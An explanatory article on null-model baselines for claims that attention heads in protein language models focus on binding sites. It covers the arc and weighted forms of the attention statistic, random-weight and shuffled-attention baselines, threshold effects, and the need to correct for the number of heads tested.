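# Null-model baselines for attention to biological sites: random-weight transformers, shuffled attention and corrections for many heads

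## What does it mean to say that an attention head focuses on binding sites?

Protein language models are neural networks that learn statistical patterns from the amino-acid sequences of proteins. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, define them by their training task, estimating how probable a sequence is. Most of these models are transformers, which are built from stacked layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head sets how much every position in the sequence draws on every other position. These attention weights are easy to extract, so researchers often compare them with databases of biologically important positions. They commonly report that a certain head "focuses on" binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. Studies of genome language models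 make similar comparisons using DNA bases instead of amino acids.

In the best-known example, *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) reports a head that directed 48.2% of its attention to binding sites, which made up 4.8% of positions in the dataset. The 48.2% can also be compared with a null-model baseline, which is the share that the same calculation gives for a model or procedure that lacks the relevant learning.

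### Proteins and their annotated positions

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the about 20 common kinds as a letter, so a protein can be stored as a string of text. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which brings together residues that are far apart in the string.

The partner at a binding site may be another protein, a small natural molecule or a drug. Vig and colleagues give the example of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the virus needs in order to replicate, whose binding site is a drug target. Post-translational modifications are chemical changes to a protein after the cell has assembled the chain. In phosphorylation, an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. Only some residue types can take a given modification, so a modification label also partly identifies the type of amino acid. *From chromatin to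 proteostasis* lists serine, threonine and tyrosine as the main acceptors of phosphate.

The labels in Vig and colleagues' study come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the global archive of experimentally determined structures. *RCSB protein data Bank* (Rose, Brown and colleagues, 2026) says the archive was founded in 1971 and now holds more than 250,000 structures. Many of these show a protein bound to a small molecule (a ligand), so software can list the residues near the ligand. The PDB's *Data Category struct_site* defines a ligand-binding record as covering the residues within a distance cutoff of the ligand. Either the depositing scientist or a program may supply the record. One example there uses a cutoff of 3.7 ångströms (0.37 billionths of a metre).

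However, a residue can be near a ligand without being part of a functional site. In *Modifications to support for SHEET and ligand SITE records in June 2021* (2021), wwPDB, the organisation that manages the archive, warned that its software produced these site records from distances alone and that they might not mark functional sites. It stopped generating them for new entries that June. Vig and colleagues obtained their labels through the archive's web interface and do not state which records the labels came from, so "binding site" in their results could often mean "residue near a ligand".

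*BioJava-ModFinder* (Gao, Prlić and colleagues, 2017) describes the software that annotates modifications on the archive's American website. The software recognises residues with a small added group, residues attached to a larger group or an ion, and cross-links between residues, such as the disulfide bond that joins two cysteines. A scan in July 2016 found 30,104 entries with modifications. About three quarters of them (22,527) contained cross-links, which fall largely on cysteine. The software also counts a histidine or cysteine that holds a zinc ion as modified. A biologist could just as well call that residue part of a metal-binding site, so modification labels and binding-site labels can overlap.

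### How a head produces its weights

Protein language models usually learn by filling in blanks. Training hides some of the residues in each sequence, typically 15% according to *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to the hidden residues. The widely used ESM-2 has 33 layers and about 650 million parameters, and *GeoEPred* reports that it was trained on about 65 million sequences. TapeBert, the main model in Vig and colleagues' study, is smaller, with 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Its training included no binding-site or modification labels, which is why a match between its attention and those labels attracted interest.

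Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that these models use. At every layer, each position in the sequence has a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed there so far. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to give a query, a key and a value. To find how much position *i* should draw on position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key:

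$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A function called softmax turns the scores from position *i* into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Every weight is positive, and the weights from one position sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.56, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08.

The division keeps scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 entries, for which the typical size of an unscaled dot product is 8. Multiplying the five scores above by 8 makes softmax give the first position more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large leave almost no gradient, the signal used to improve the parameters in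 training. As the multiplication by 8 shows, the spread of the scores governs how concentrated a head's attention is, whatever the head attends to.

The head's output at position *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector already at that position. By the eleventh layer, the vector at position *j* carries information from many other positions, and the identity of residue *j* may be only a small part of what a head attending to that position picks up. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so head 11-6 is the sixth head of the eleventh layer.

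### Two forms of the attention-focus statistic

The phrase "48% of its attention" suggests that someone added up attention weights. Vig and colleagues' main analysis counts arcs instead. An arc is a pair of positions whose attention weight exceeds a threshold θ, which they set at 0.3. Let *a<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if position *j* is annotated and 0 if it is not. The arc form of the statistic, over a set of sequences *X*, is

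$$p_{\text{arc}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i,j} a_j \, [\alpha_{ij} > \theta]}{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i,j} [\alpha_{ij} > \theta]}$$

where the square bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the number of arcs that land on annotated positions, divided by the number of arcs. An appendix to the study also gives a weighted form, which has no threshold:

$$p_{\text{wt}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i,j} a_j \, \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}}$$

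An invented protein of five residues shows how much the two can differ. Its sequence is M, C, G, H, K, and only H is annotated. Each row gives the attention weights from one position, with the arcs in bold.

| From | to M | to C | to G | to H (site) | to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.20 |
| G | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
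| H | **0.40** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| K | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Three weights exceed 0.3, and two of them point to H, so the arc form gives 2/3, or 67%. The weights in the H column add up to 1.30 and all the weights add up to 5, so the weighted form gives 26%. Both numbers describe the same head correctly. The arc form ignores G and K because neither has an outgoing weight above 0.3. If the weight from G to H rises from 0.05 to 0.29 and the other weights from G shrink to compensate, the arc form stays at 67% while the weighted form rises to 31%. If the weight then rises to 0.31, it creates a fourth arc, and the arc form jumps to 75% while the weighted form stays at about 31%.

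Because the weights from a position sum to 1, each position can be the source of at most three arcs at a threshold of 0.3, and many will be the source of none. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a sequence of ordinary length produces no arcs, so the arc form is undefined for it. Vig and colleagues reported a head only if it had at least 100 arcs across the dataset. They also excluded attention to the special markers that frame each sequence, since earlier work on text models had found that heads attend to the closing marker when their usual function doesn't apply. With the markers excluded, a head that sends nine tenths of its weight to them can still score highly on the remaining tenth.

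### What chance alone would give

The simplest baseline is the background frequency, the fraction of all pairs of positions whose target is annotated. The invented protein has 25 pairs, 5 of which point to H, so its background frequency is 20%. For a single sequence, perfectly even attention gives exactly this value in the weighted form. Across sequences of unequal length, the two values can differ, because a protein contributes pairs in proportion to the square of its length. For example, if one protein has 100 residues and 10 sites and another has 400 residues and 8 sites, the background frequency over pairs is 2.5%, but even attention gives 3.6% in the weighted form, which is the fraction of residues that are sites. A difference of that size hardly matters for a head at 48%, but it could change the conclusion for a head at 5%.

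The 48.2% can only be interpreted against a baseline. If binding sites made up 45% of all positions, a head that attended to every position equally would score nearly as high. The background frequency is 4.8%, so the head's figure is ten times what uniform attention would give. That ratio alone doesn't show that the head's attention is related to binding, because real heads don't attend uniformly. A head may attend more to a certain amino acid, or to the immediate neighbours of each residue, for reasons unconnected with binding. If binding sites happen to be common among those positions, the head will still exceed the background frequency.

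A null model is a model or procedure that keeps some properties of the original and destroys the one under test, so that a researcher can see what scores to expect without it. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a score at least as high as the observed one. It is not the probability that the null model is true. A small p-value means that this null model would rarely produce such a score, but untested null models might produce one more often.

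The p-value depends on what the null model keeps fixed, even with only five residues. Suppose first that each of the three arcs could have landed on any of the five positions, independently and with equal probability. The chance that two or more hit H is then 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 0.10. Now suppose that the arcs stay where they are, two on H and one on M, and that the annotation could have fallen on any of the five residues with equal probability. A score of 67% or more then requires the annotation to fall on H, which has a probability of 0.20. The second p-value is about twice as large for the same data because the second null model preserves the head's tendency to send several arcs to the same position.

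With real data, it is usually easy to get a small p-value. Given 50,000 independent arcs, a share of 5.1% against a background of 4.8% already yields a p-value below 0.001, yet few biologists would care about such a head. It matters more whether the null model preserves the uninteresting preferences a head might have. Researchers have tried networks with random weights and shuffled copies of a trained model's attention, which preserve quite different properties. The 48.2% also comes from TapeBert's highest-scoring head, and the best of many heads will look better by chance than one picked in advance.

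### An association between weights and labels

Even a share far above every baseline supports only a limited claim. The statistic measures what fraction of a head's arcs land on binding sites, so a head can score well even if most sites in the dataset get no strong attention from it. Attention can also be poor at detecting sites overall. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) tested ESM-2 on 465 proteins with every residue labeled. The score was how often a method ranked a binding residue above a non-binding one, and guessing would score 0.5. The model's attention scored 0.634, while a linear classifier using its internal vectors scored 0.885, so that attention score evidently misses much of what ESM-2 encodes about binding sites.

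The statistic also does not show that a head causes anything. Vig and colleagues call their analyses "purely associative" and disclaim any causal link between attention and the model's behaviour. One reason for caution is that a head passes on value vectors multiplied by weights, so a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026) make the same point in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, where they describe attention as the product of the weight and the size of the vector. Later layers may also not use what a head contributes. Hunklinger and Ferruz warn that a model may capture a biologically relevant interaction in its attention and still not use it when generating a sequence. They cite work on text models in which removing input-dependent attention lowered performance by only 8% on average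 across six benchmarks.

A head that attends to binding sites can score high on the attention-focus statistic even if it has no measurable effect on any prediction. Some recent work therefore measures a head's output along with its attention weights. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated segments, includes a copying score, which measures whether a head raises the model's preference for the residue it attends to most strongly from the masked position.

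## What did the first large study of protein attention find?

Vig and colleagues at Salesforce Research released *BERTology Meets Biology* in June 2020 and its final version in March 2021. Other researchers had already shown that the vectors a protein model produces carry information about structure and function, but they had not examined its attention weights. The study compared those weights with pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein, with binding sites and with chemical modifications. Later work, such as Hunklinger and Ferruz's review, still cites it for the claim that heads specialise in such features.

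### Five models and their test proteins

The final version covers five models that other groups had already trained. TapeBert comes from TAPE, a benchmark suite for protein models, and the other four come from the ProtTrans project.

| Model | Design | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Parameters | Training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | BERT | 12 | 12 | 144 | 94 million | 31 million |
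| ProtBert | BERT | 30 | 16 | 480 | 420 million | 216 million |
| ProtBert-BFD | BERT | 30 | 16 | 480 | 420 million | 2.1 billion |
| ProtAlbert | ALBERT | 12 | 64 | 768 | 224 million | 216 million |
| ProtXLNet | XLNet | 30 | 16 | 480 | 409 million | 216 million |

Unlike BERT, ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer, so ProtAlbert's 768 heads share 64 sets of query and key matrices. XLNet models learn by predicting the residues of a sequence one after another in a shuffled order, rather than by filling in blanks as the other four models do.

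Vig and colleagues randomly sampled up to 5,000 proteins for each analysis. For binding sites, they drew from a set of 5,734 that included only proteins with binding-site labels from the PDB. The 4.8% background therefore describes proteins with known binding sites and would probably be lower across all proteins. The team scored heads with the arc form of the statistic.

### Contacts between residues

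The study's most striking result concerns contacts, which are pairs of residues that lie close together in the folded protein but not next to each other in the chain (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020, *(Re)Discovering Protein Structure and Function Through Language Modeling*, a short workshop paper on the same project). Salesforce's web article of the same title, written for general readers, gives the cutoffs as within 8 ångströms in the structure and at least six positions apart in the chain. Only 1.3% of all pairs qualify. In the final version of the study, between 44.5% and 63.2% of the arcs from each model's best head went to contacts, and these heads were in the deepest layers.

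Later work supports the finding that a few heads carry most of the contact information. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, cites an earlier analysis in which 6 of ProtBert-BFD's 480 heads carried most of it. Thorstenson ranked the heads of newer models using as few as 10 proteins with known structures, then averaged the attention maps of the best heads to predict contacts in other proteins. This beat the categorical Jacobian by nine percentage points on 29 proteins that ESM-2 had probably not seen in training. The categorical Jacobian substitutes every residue in turn and measures how the model's predictions change at other positions.

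Thorstenson chose the heads on one set of proteins and scored them on another, whereas Vig and colleagues reported the best head's percentage on the same proteins they had used to pick it. Thorstenson also removed proteins that resembled the training data, which the 2020–2021 study did not do. Both contact methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on the filtered proteins than on an older benchmark. Some of that drop may have occurred because the filtered proteins were harder, but overlap with the training data probably raised earlier contact scores somewhat.

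ESM-2's contact predictions also depend heavily on which amino acids are present. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, renamed the amino acids consistently across all sequences, replacing every alanine, for example, with the same other letter. Renaming preserves the pattern of which positions vary together during evolution, and classical methods that predict contacts from this pattern gave the same predictions as before. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original predicted contacts, averaged over nine proteins. When the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

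The strangeness of the renamed sequences may not fully explain the failure. Contact predictions kept getting worse after Batra and Keluskar had renamed about six amino acids, even though the model's measure of how unusual the sequences were had stopped rising. ESM-2's trained contact predictor, which takes attention maps as input, failed in the same way. Attention does contain contact information, but that information seems to depend on the identity of the residues. This dependence matters even more for binding sites, where the statistic takes into account only the residue receiving attention.

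### Binding sites and modifications

In four of the five models, the best heads exceeded the 4.8% background for binding sites about tenfold.

| Model | Highest share on binding sites | Average over heads |
|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| ProtBert | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtAlbert | 22 heads above 50% | 19.8% |
| ProtXLNet | 15.1% | 6.2% |

ProtAlbert's 22 heads, apparently the strongest evidence in the table, could come from as few as two sets of matrices, because heads with the same number use the same matrices in all 12 layers. They are therefore not 22 separate findings. ProtXLNet falls well short of the other models, and Vig and colleagues could not tell whether its architecture or its training task was responsible.

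Modifications gave a higher ratio in fewer heads. TapeBert's head 11-6 sent 64% of its arcs to modified residues, 80 times their 0.8% share of positions. The same head also had TapeBert's highest share for binding sites, 48.2%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so if they come from the same arcs, at least 12% of those arcs must land on residues that carry both labels. A cysteine or histidine that binds zinc could be one such residue. The two results are therefore not independent and may partly reflect the same attention pattern.

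### The average head also exceeds the background

The averages in the table are harder to explain than the highest scores. Heads average 13.2% in TapeBert, almost three times the 4.8% background, and 19.8% in ProtAlbert. If only a few heads specialised in binding sites, most of the others should score near the background. A few extreme heads can raise an average, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the workshop paper, which used an earlier form of the statistic, Vig and colleagues found that the mean across heads was above the background in most layers of TapeBert.

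Most heads may really have learned something about binding, or 4.8% may be too low a baseline because many heads are biased towards certain amino acids. In the workshop analysis, 14 of the 20 amino acids each received more than a quarter of at least one head's attention, and head 1-11 gave 78% of its attention to proline. *Induction Meets Biology* found a similar pattern in ESM-3, a newer model, where 43 of the 149 heads that consistently mattered for completing repeated segments were biased towards particular amino acids.

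Suppose 15% of the histidines in a dataset are binding residues. A head that sends every arc to a randomly chosen histidine will score 15%, about the same as the average head in ProtBert, without having learned anything about binding.

Short proteins may contribute too. Weights above 0.3 are probably easier to reach in a short sequence, because softmax divides the weight among fewer positions. A ten-residue binding site also takes up 10% of a protein with 100 residues but 2.5% of one with 400. A head that produced most of its arcs in short proteins could therefore exceed the dataset's background even if it had no preference for sites.

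TapeBert's best head reaches 48.2%, which is ten times the background but less than four times the model's own average. The average head is not a null model, since it belongs to the same trained network and may itself have learned about binding, but the comparison still makes the best head's result look more modest.

### A different top head in the first version

The first version of the study, in June 2020, used the weighted form of the statistic, discarding attention weights below 0.1 and adding up the rest. By this measure, TapeBert's top head for binding sites was 7-1, with 34%. The final version instead counted arcs with weights above 0.3, and head 11-6 came first with about 48%. The model was the same in both versions, so the ranking depends on the statistic.

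An invented pair of heads shows how this can happen. Each has 100 strong weights of 0.6 and 300 weak weights of 0.2.

| | Strong weights on sites | Weak weights on sites | Weighted share, floor of 0.1 | Share of arcs above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 30% | 50% |
| Head B | 40 of 100 | 90 of 300 | 35% | 40% |

Head B ranks first on the weighted form because it has many weak weights, which often fall on sites. The higher threshold used for arcs removes those weights, so head A ranks first there. Both rankings are valid, but a reader who sees only one may think the top head is the same under every measure.

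The percentage for a given head depends on the attention threshold. For head 7-1, the workshop paper gives 34% with a minimum weight of 0.1 and 44% when only weights above 0.9 count. For head 12-4, the best contact head, the share rises from 28% to 76%. The Salesforce article leads with the figures for weights above 0.9, so general readers saw the most favourable numbers first. In the slides for their 2021 conference talk, Vig and colleagues still used head 7-1 to illustrate binding sites, although the final paper ranks head 11-6 first.

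The two versions also differ on which layers contain these heads. The workshop paper reports the effect mainly in the last six layers, where 15 heads had more than 20% of their attention on binding sites. The final version reports it across most layers, and Hunklinger and Ferruz repeat this.

The early method had no null model and no conventional significance test. The workshop paper calls the layer averages "significantly higher" than the background without testing the difference. It refers readers to a significance test in the appendix, but the analysis there is a calibration analysis. Vig and colleagues grouped pairs of residues by attention weight and calculated how often each group hit a contact or a binding site, with 95% confidence intervals. For contacts in head 12-4, the hit rate closely tracked the weight (a correlation of 0.97). For binding sites in head 7-1, it tracked the weight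 up to about 0.5 and then levelled off.

That analysis shows that stronger attention in head 7-1 goes with a higher chance of a binding site, at least up to a point. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty in each group's hit rate. They don't account for the fact that head 7-1 was chosen as the best of 144, or that it may attend more to certain amino acids.

### The proposed explanation and the added checks

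Vig and colleagues explain the binding-site result by evolution. A protein's function depends largely on what it binds, so its binding residues tend to stay the same while the rest of the sequence changes. Some arrangements of binding residues also occur mainly in particular protein families. Attending to a binding site may therefore help a model identify the kind of protein and so predict hidden residues elsewhere in the chain.

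They also point out that head 7-1 attends to binding sites from an average distance of 124 positions. This rules out a head that looks only at neighbouring residues, but it is little evidence that the head tracks binding, because two positions picked at random in a chain of 370 residues are about as far apart on average.

The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it would fit equally well if the head attended to conserved residues of every kind, including those that stay the same because the protein needs them to fold properly. Such a head would also attend to many binding sites. The study's analysis measures only associations, so it does not test whether attending to binding sites helps the model's predictions.

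To check the percentages, the final version adds a null model made from shuffled attention and a significance test for each head, corrected for the number of heads tested. The team adopted shuffled attention after a model with random weights failed to provide a usable baseline.

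## What does a transformer with random weights attend to?

With standard starting weights, a transformer attends almost equally to every position in the sequence. Vig and colleagues considered two models when looking for a null model. One was a random-weight model, which has the trained model's architecture but randomly generated parameters, and the other was trained on randomly shuffled sequences. Neither produced an attention weight above 0.3, the threshold for an arc, on any protein in the dataset. The arc form of the statistic is undefined without arcs, so there was no baseline percentage to compare with 48.2%.

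Strong attention is weak evidence that a model has learned anything, because random weights also produce it when they are drawn on a large enough scale. Vig and colleagues concluded that strong attention weights could not exist by chance, but this holds only for one way of choosing random weights. They also concluded, correctly, that the existence of strong attention weights gives no information about where those weights point.

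### How large the scores are before training

A copy of TapeBert's code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, fills every weight matrix and embedding with independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation *s* = 0.02. The embeddings are vectors that represent each residue type and each position in the chain. Before each layer, layer normalisation rescales the vector at every position so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1.

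This is enough to work out how much attention scores vary. The vector at each position has length *d* (768 in TapeBert), and each query or key has length *d<sub>k</sub>* (64).

1. Each entry of a query is a sum of *d* products, each a random weight times an input entry. A product has variance *s*² on average, so the query entry has variance *d·s*². The same is true of keys.
2. A query entry times a key entry has variance (*d·s*²)². The dot product adds up *d<sub>k</sub>* of these, which gives *d<sub>k</sub>*(*d·s*²)².
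3. Dividing the dot product by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>* divides its variance by *d<sub>k</sub>*, so the length of the key drops out.

$$\text{standard deviation of a score} = d\,s^2 = 768 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.31$$

In a protein of 250 residues, perfectly even attention gives each position a weight of 0.4%. With a spread of 0.31, most weights lie between about 0.2% and 0.7%. For one position to receive a weight of 0.3, its exponentiated score must equal 0.3/0.7 times the sum over the other 249 positions. Each of those contributes about 1.05 on average, so

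$$\text{score} \approx \ln\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 249 \times 1.05\right) \approx 4.7$$

That is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, fewer than one draw in 10<sup>50</sup> is that high. The true distribution has somewhat heavier tails, because a score is a sum of products, but 5,000 proteins of this length and 144 heads give only about 45 billion pairs, so the expected number of arcs is still practically zero. Even for proteins of 100 residues, the threshold is 12 standard deviations above the mean, and arcs would appear occasionally only in chains of about ten residues.

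Measurements on other transformers agree. *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging* (2026) measured attention scores under eight initialisation schemes, with key lengths from 32 to 2,048. The scores clustered around zero, more tightly when the network used layer normalisation. Two theoretical papers, *Mind the Gap* (2024) and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), derive that attention is nearly even in very wide networks whose initial weights are scaled down as width grows.

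The starting weights of BERT-style models do not shrink in this way. The settings files for two of the other models in the study, Hugging Face's *prot_bert_bfd / config.json* and *prot_albert / config.json*, give the same 0.02 at larger widths. The spread of the scores therefore grows in proportion to width.

| Model | Width *d* | Spread *d·s*² | Score needed for a weight of 0.3 among 250 residues | Distance in standard deviations |
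|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 768 | 0.31 | 4.7 | 15 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 1,024 | 0.41 | 4.8 | 12 |
| ProtAlbert | 4,096 | 1.64 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

About one normal draw in 8,000 lies more than 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so if the last row is accurate, a random ProtAlbert would have about eight arcs per head in a protein of 250 residues. Vig and colleagues found none, but they do not say which of their five models they randomised. If they randomised only TapeBert, the calculation predicts their result.

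A random ProtAlbert might also have no arcs because the vectors at different positions are too alike. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, and these differences shrink as the vectors become more alike. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes how uniform attention gives every position the same average of the others, until all positions carry nearly the same vector. The paper calls this rank collapse. If it happens in a random ProtAlbert, the formula would overstate how much the scores differ within a protein, and only a test run could show by how much.

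### Why training on shuffled sequences also gave flat attention

The second failed null model had been trained, so its flat attention probably has a different cause. Shuffling a protein's residues destroys their order and leaves only its composition, so the best guess for a hidden residue depends only on how many residues of each type the rest of the chain contains. A head can collect those counts by averaging equally over all positions, so training on shuffled sequences does little to make heads concentrate on any one position.

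Heads that average in this way also occur in ordinary text models. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports such heads in BERT, the text model whose design TapeBert follows. These heads, mostly in the lower layers, typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention. A threshold of 0.3 would leave them without arcs even though they are useful.

A model trained on shuffled sequences could be an informative baseline with a different statistic, because it shows what a network can learn from composition alone. But each new copy needs a full training run, whereas a random-weight model needs none.

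### Scoring a random model without a threshold

Both null models still produce a full set of attention weights, so the baseline disappeared only because of the threshold. Under the weighted form, which has no threshold, a random TapeBert should score close to the fraction of residues that are sites.

Another option is to keep a fixed number of arcs per position. Let *T<sub>k</sub>*(*i*) be the *k* targets to which position *i* attends most strongly, however small the weights are. The statistic becomes

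$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in T_k(i)} a_j}{k \sum_{x \in X} |x|}$$

where |*x*| is the number of residues in the protein. Every head, trained or random, then contributes the same number of arcs, and long and short proteins count in proportion to their length.

However, a statistic based on a fixed number of arcs compares where heads attend but ignores how strongly. In a random model, the strongest target might receive a weight of 0.8% and the runner-up 0.79%. The statistic counts the arc to the strongest target the same as a trained head's arc with a weight of 60%. This is a good reason to report the weighted form as well.

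### Why the random score can differ from the background

A random network still receives the real protein. In TapeBert, the input vector at each position is the sum of three embeddings: one for the residue type, one for the place in the chain, and one that is the same at every position. All three are initialized with the same variance, so each accounts for about a third of the sum's variance.

The shared third adds the same amount to every target's score, so softmax cancels it. For a given source position, the residue third gives every histidine in the protein the same bonus or penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.31/√3, or about 0.18. Part of this varies with the source position, because different positions have different queries. The part that is the same for all source positions has a standard deviation of 0.31/3, or about 0.10. So even before training, a typical head attends to a given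 amino acid about 10% more or less than its frequency would predict.

The effect on the weighted form is small. In the extreme case where every binding site is a histidine and sites make up 4.8% of residues, a typical random head would score between 4.3% and 5.3%. If all the layers behaved like the first, the best of 144 heads would score about 6.3%. The actual range should be narrower, because real binding sites contain many residue types, whose bonuses and penalties partly cancel.

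Top arcs magnify the same preference because they depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Within one source position, the residue part and the place part of the score vary equally, so the strongest target usually belongs to a residue type that the head favours. Suppose a head's general preference for histidine is two standard deviations above average. Histidines then get about 23% more weight than under even attention, but by a rough calculation they get several times their share of the top arcs. A random baseline based on top arcs will therefore vary much more from head to head than one based on attention weight.

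Residue identity seems to survive many random layers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from the internal vectors of text models. Features from the randomised versions tended to respond to one or a few word fragments, even in deep layers, while those from the trained model became more general with depth. By the same logic, a random head in layer 11 of a protein model could still favour cysteine or histidine.

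A residue's position in the chain also affects how much attention it receives. In TapeBert, a head with random weights may give position 57 slightly more attention in every protein. This matters only if many of the proteins have binding sites at the same positions, as closely related proteins often do.

The effect is far larger in models that read from left to right, as many generative models do. In such a model, position *i* can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, an untrained model gives each of these positions a weight of about 1/*i*. Earlier positions receive more attention in total because more positions can attend to them. In a chain of 250 residues, these weights put about 60% of all attention on the first quarter and about 3% on the last. Counting only the allowed pairs does not correct for this, because only 44% of them have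 their target in the first quarter. A protein family with its binding site near the start would therefore score well above any simple background in an untrained model. The weighted score of a random-weight model already includes this effect.

### Random baselines in studies of grammar

Before the protein study, researchers had used random-weight baselines to test whether attention heads in BERT, a text model, follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object.

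Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the grammatical structure of a sentence from the attention weights of all BERT's heads, together with standard word vectors. It linked 77% of words to the correct partner. Their random baseline, which kept BERT's trained word and position embeddings but randomized all other weights, reached 30%, only slightly better than the 26% from always choosing the next word to the right. A classifier that used only the word vectors and the distance between words reached 58%, making it a much stronger baseline than the random-weight transformer.

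Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, scored single heads by taking, for each word, the other word that received the most attention. This is the top-arc method with *k* = 1, so their random BERT did get a score. They also tested a positional rule that always chose the word at the most common distance for the relation. Zheng and Liu (2023), in *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?*, repeated the comparison for Chinese.

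| Study | Relation | Best trained head | Positional rule | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Htut and colleagues | Verb and object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Htut and colleagues | Noun and adjective | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Htut and colleagues | Adverbial clause | 26.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| Zheng and Liu | Verb and object | 74.6% | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Zheng and Liu | Compound word | 90.3% | 90.3% | 6.7% |

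Chance accounts for most of the scores from random weights. Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of an arc, so two related words counted as a match if either one picked the other. In a sentence of 20 words, each word has a 1 in 19 chance of picking any given other word, so the chance of a match is about 10%. BERT with random weights scored between 11% and 22% across the 15 relations in the English study.

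On Chinese compound words, the best trained head scores 84 percentage points higher than random BERT but does no better than a rule that always picks the next word. The positional rule also beat random BERT on 14 of the 15 English relations. Random weights are easy to beat in these studies because a random head has no strong attention pattern of any kind, while the interesting alternative to "this head follows grammar" is usually a simple but strong pattern. For proteins, the corresponding pattern might be attention to cysteine. A trained head with that pattern could easily beat every random head on binding sites.

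### Ways to randomise a model

The studies so far either drew new weights by the standard rule or kept the embeddings. Other constructions keep different parts of the trained model. Heap and colleagues applied four of the five constructions in the table to Pythia, a family of text models, to test whether common quality scores for extracted features distinguish a trained network from a random one. The scores often did not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for testing interpretability findings against randomised networks, lists the fifth construction, the re-initialised block.

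| Construction | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | The architecture and the starting rule | What does the statistic look like before any training? |
| Norm-matched weights | Also the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Could weights as large as the trained ones, but without their pattern, give this score? |
| Norm-matched weights with trained embeddings | Also the learned vectors for each residue type | How much do the learned residue vectors contribute on their own? |
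| One layer or block with new random weights | All the other trained layers | Does the score depend on what that layer learned? |
| Random inputs to the trained model | All the trained layers | How much of the pattern appears whatever the sequence is? |

**Step-0 weights** are the values a model had before its first training step. Pythia's developers published theirs. For most protein models, a researcher would have to draw new weights by the same initialization rule, which works equally well if the rule is known. For TapeBert, this produces nearly flat attention, so this null is easy to beat with the weighted form.

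**Norm-matched weights** come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. Heap and colleagues included this version because training can greatly change the size of the parameters. The norm-matched networks are a more demanding comparison than the step-0 network because they resembled the trained network more closely on several of their measures, especially in larger models.

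**Keeping the trained embeddings** matters more for text than for proteins. A text model has tens of thousands of word fragments, and their embeddings can encode facts about the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the embeddings of place names already contain part of the places' geographical coordinates. TapeBert has only 30 symbols, and its embedding of histidine can encode what histidines have in common, but not whether a particular histidine binds zinc. Trained embeddings might still be similar for chemically similar residues, so a random head that attends strongly to one would tend to attend strongly to the others. If binding sites are rich in such a group, keeping the trained embeddings should give a higher and more realistic baseline than fully random weights.

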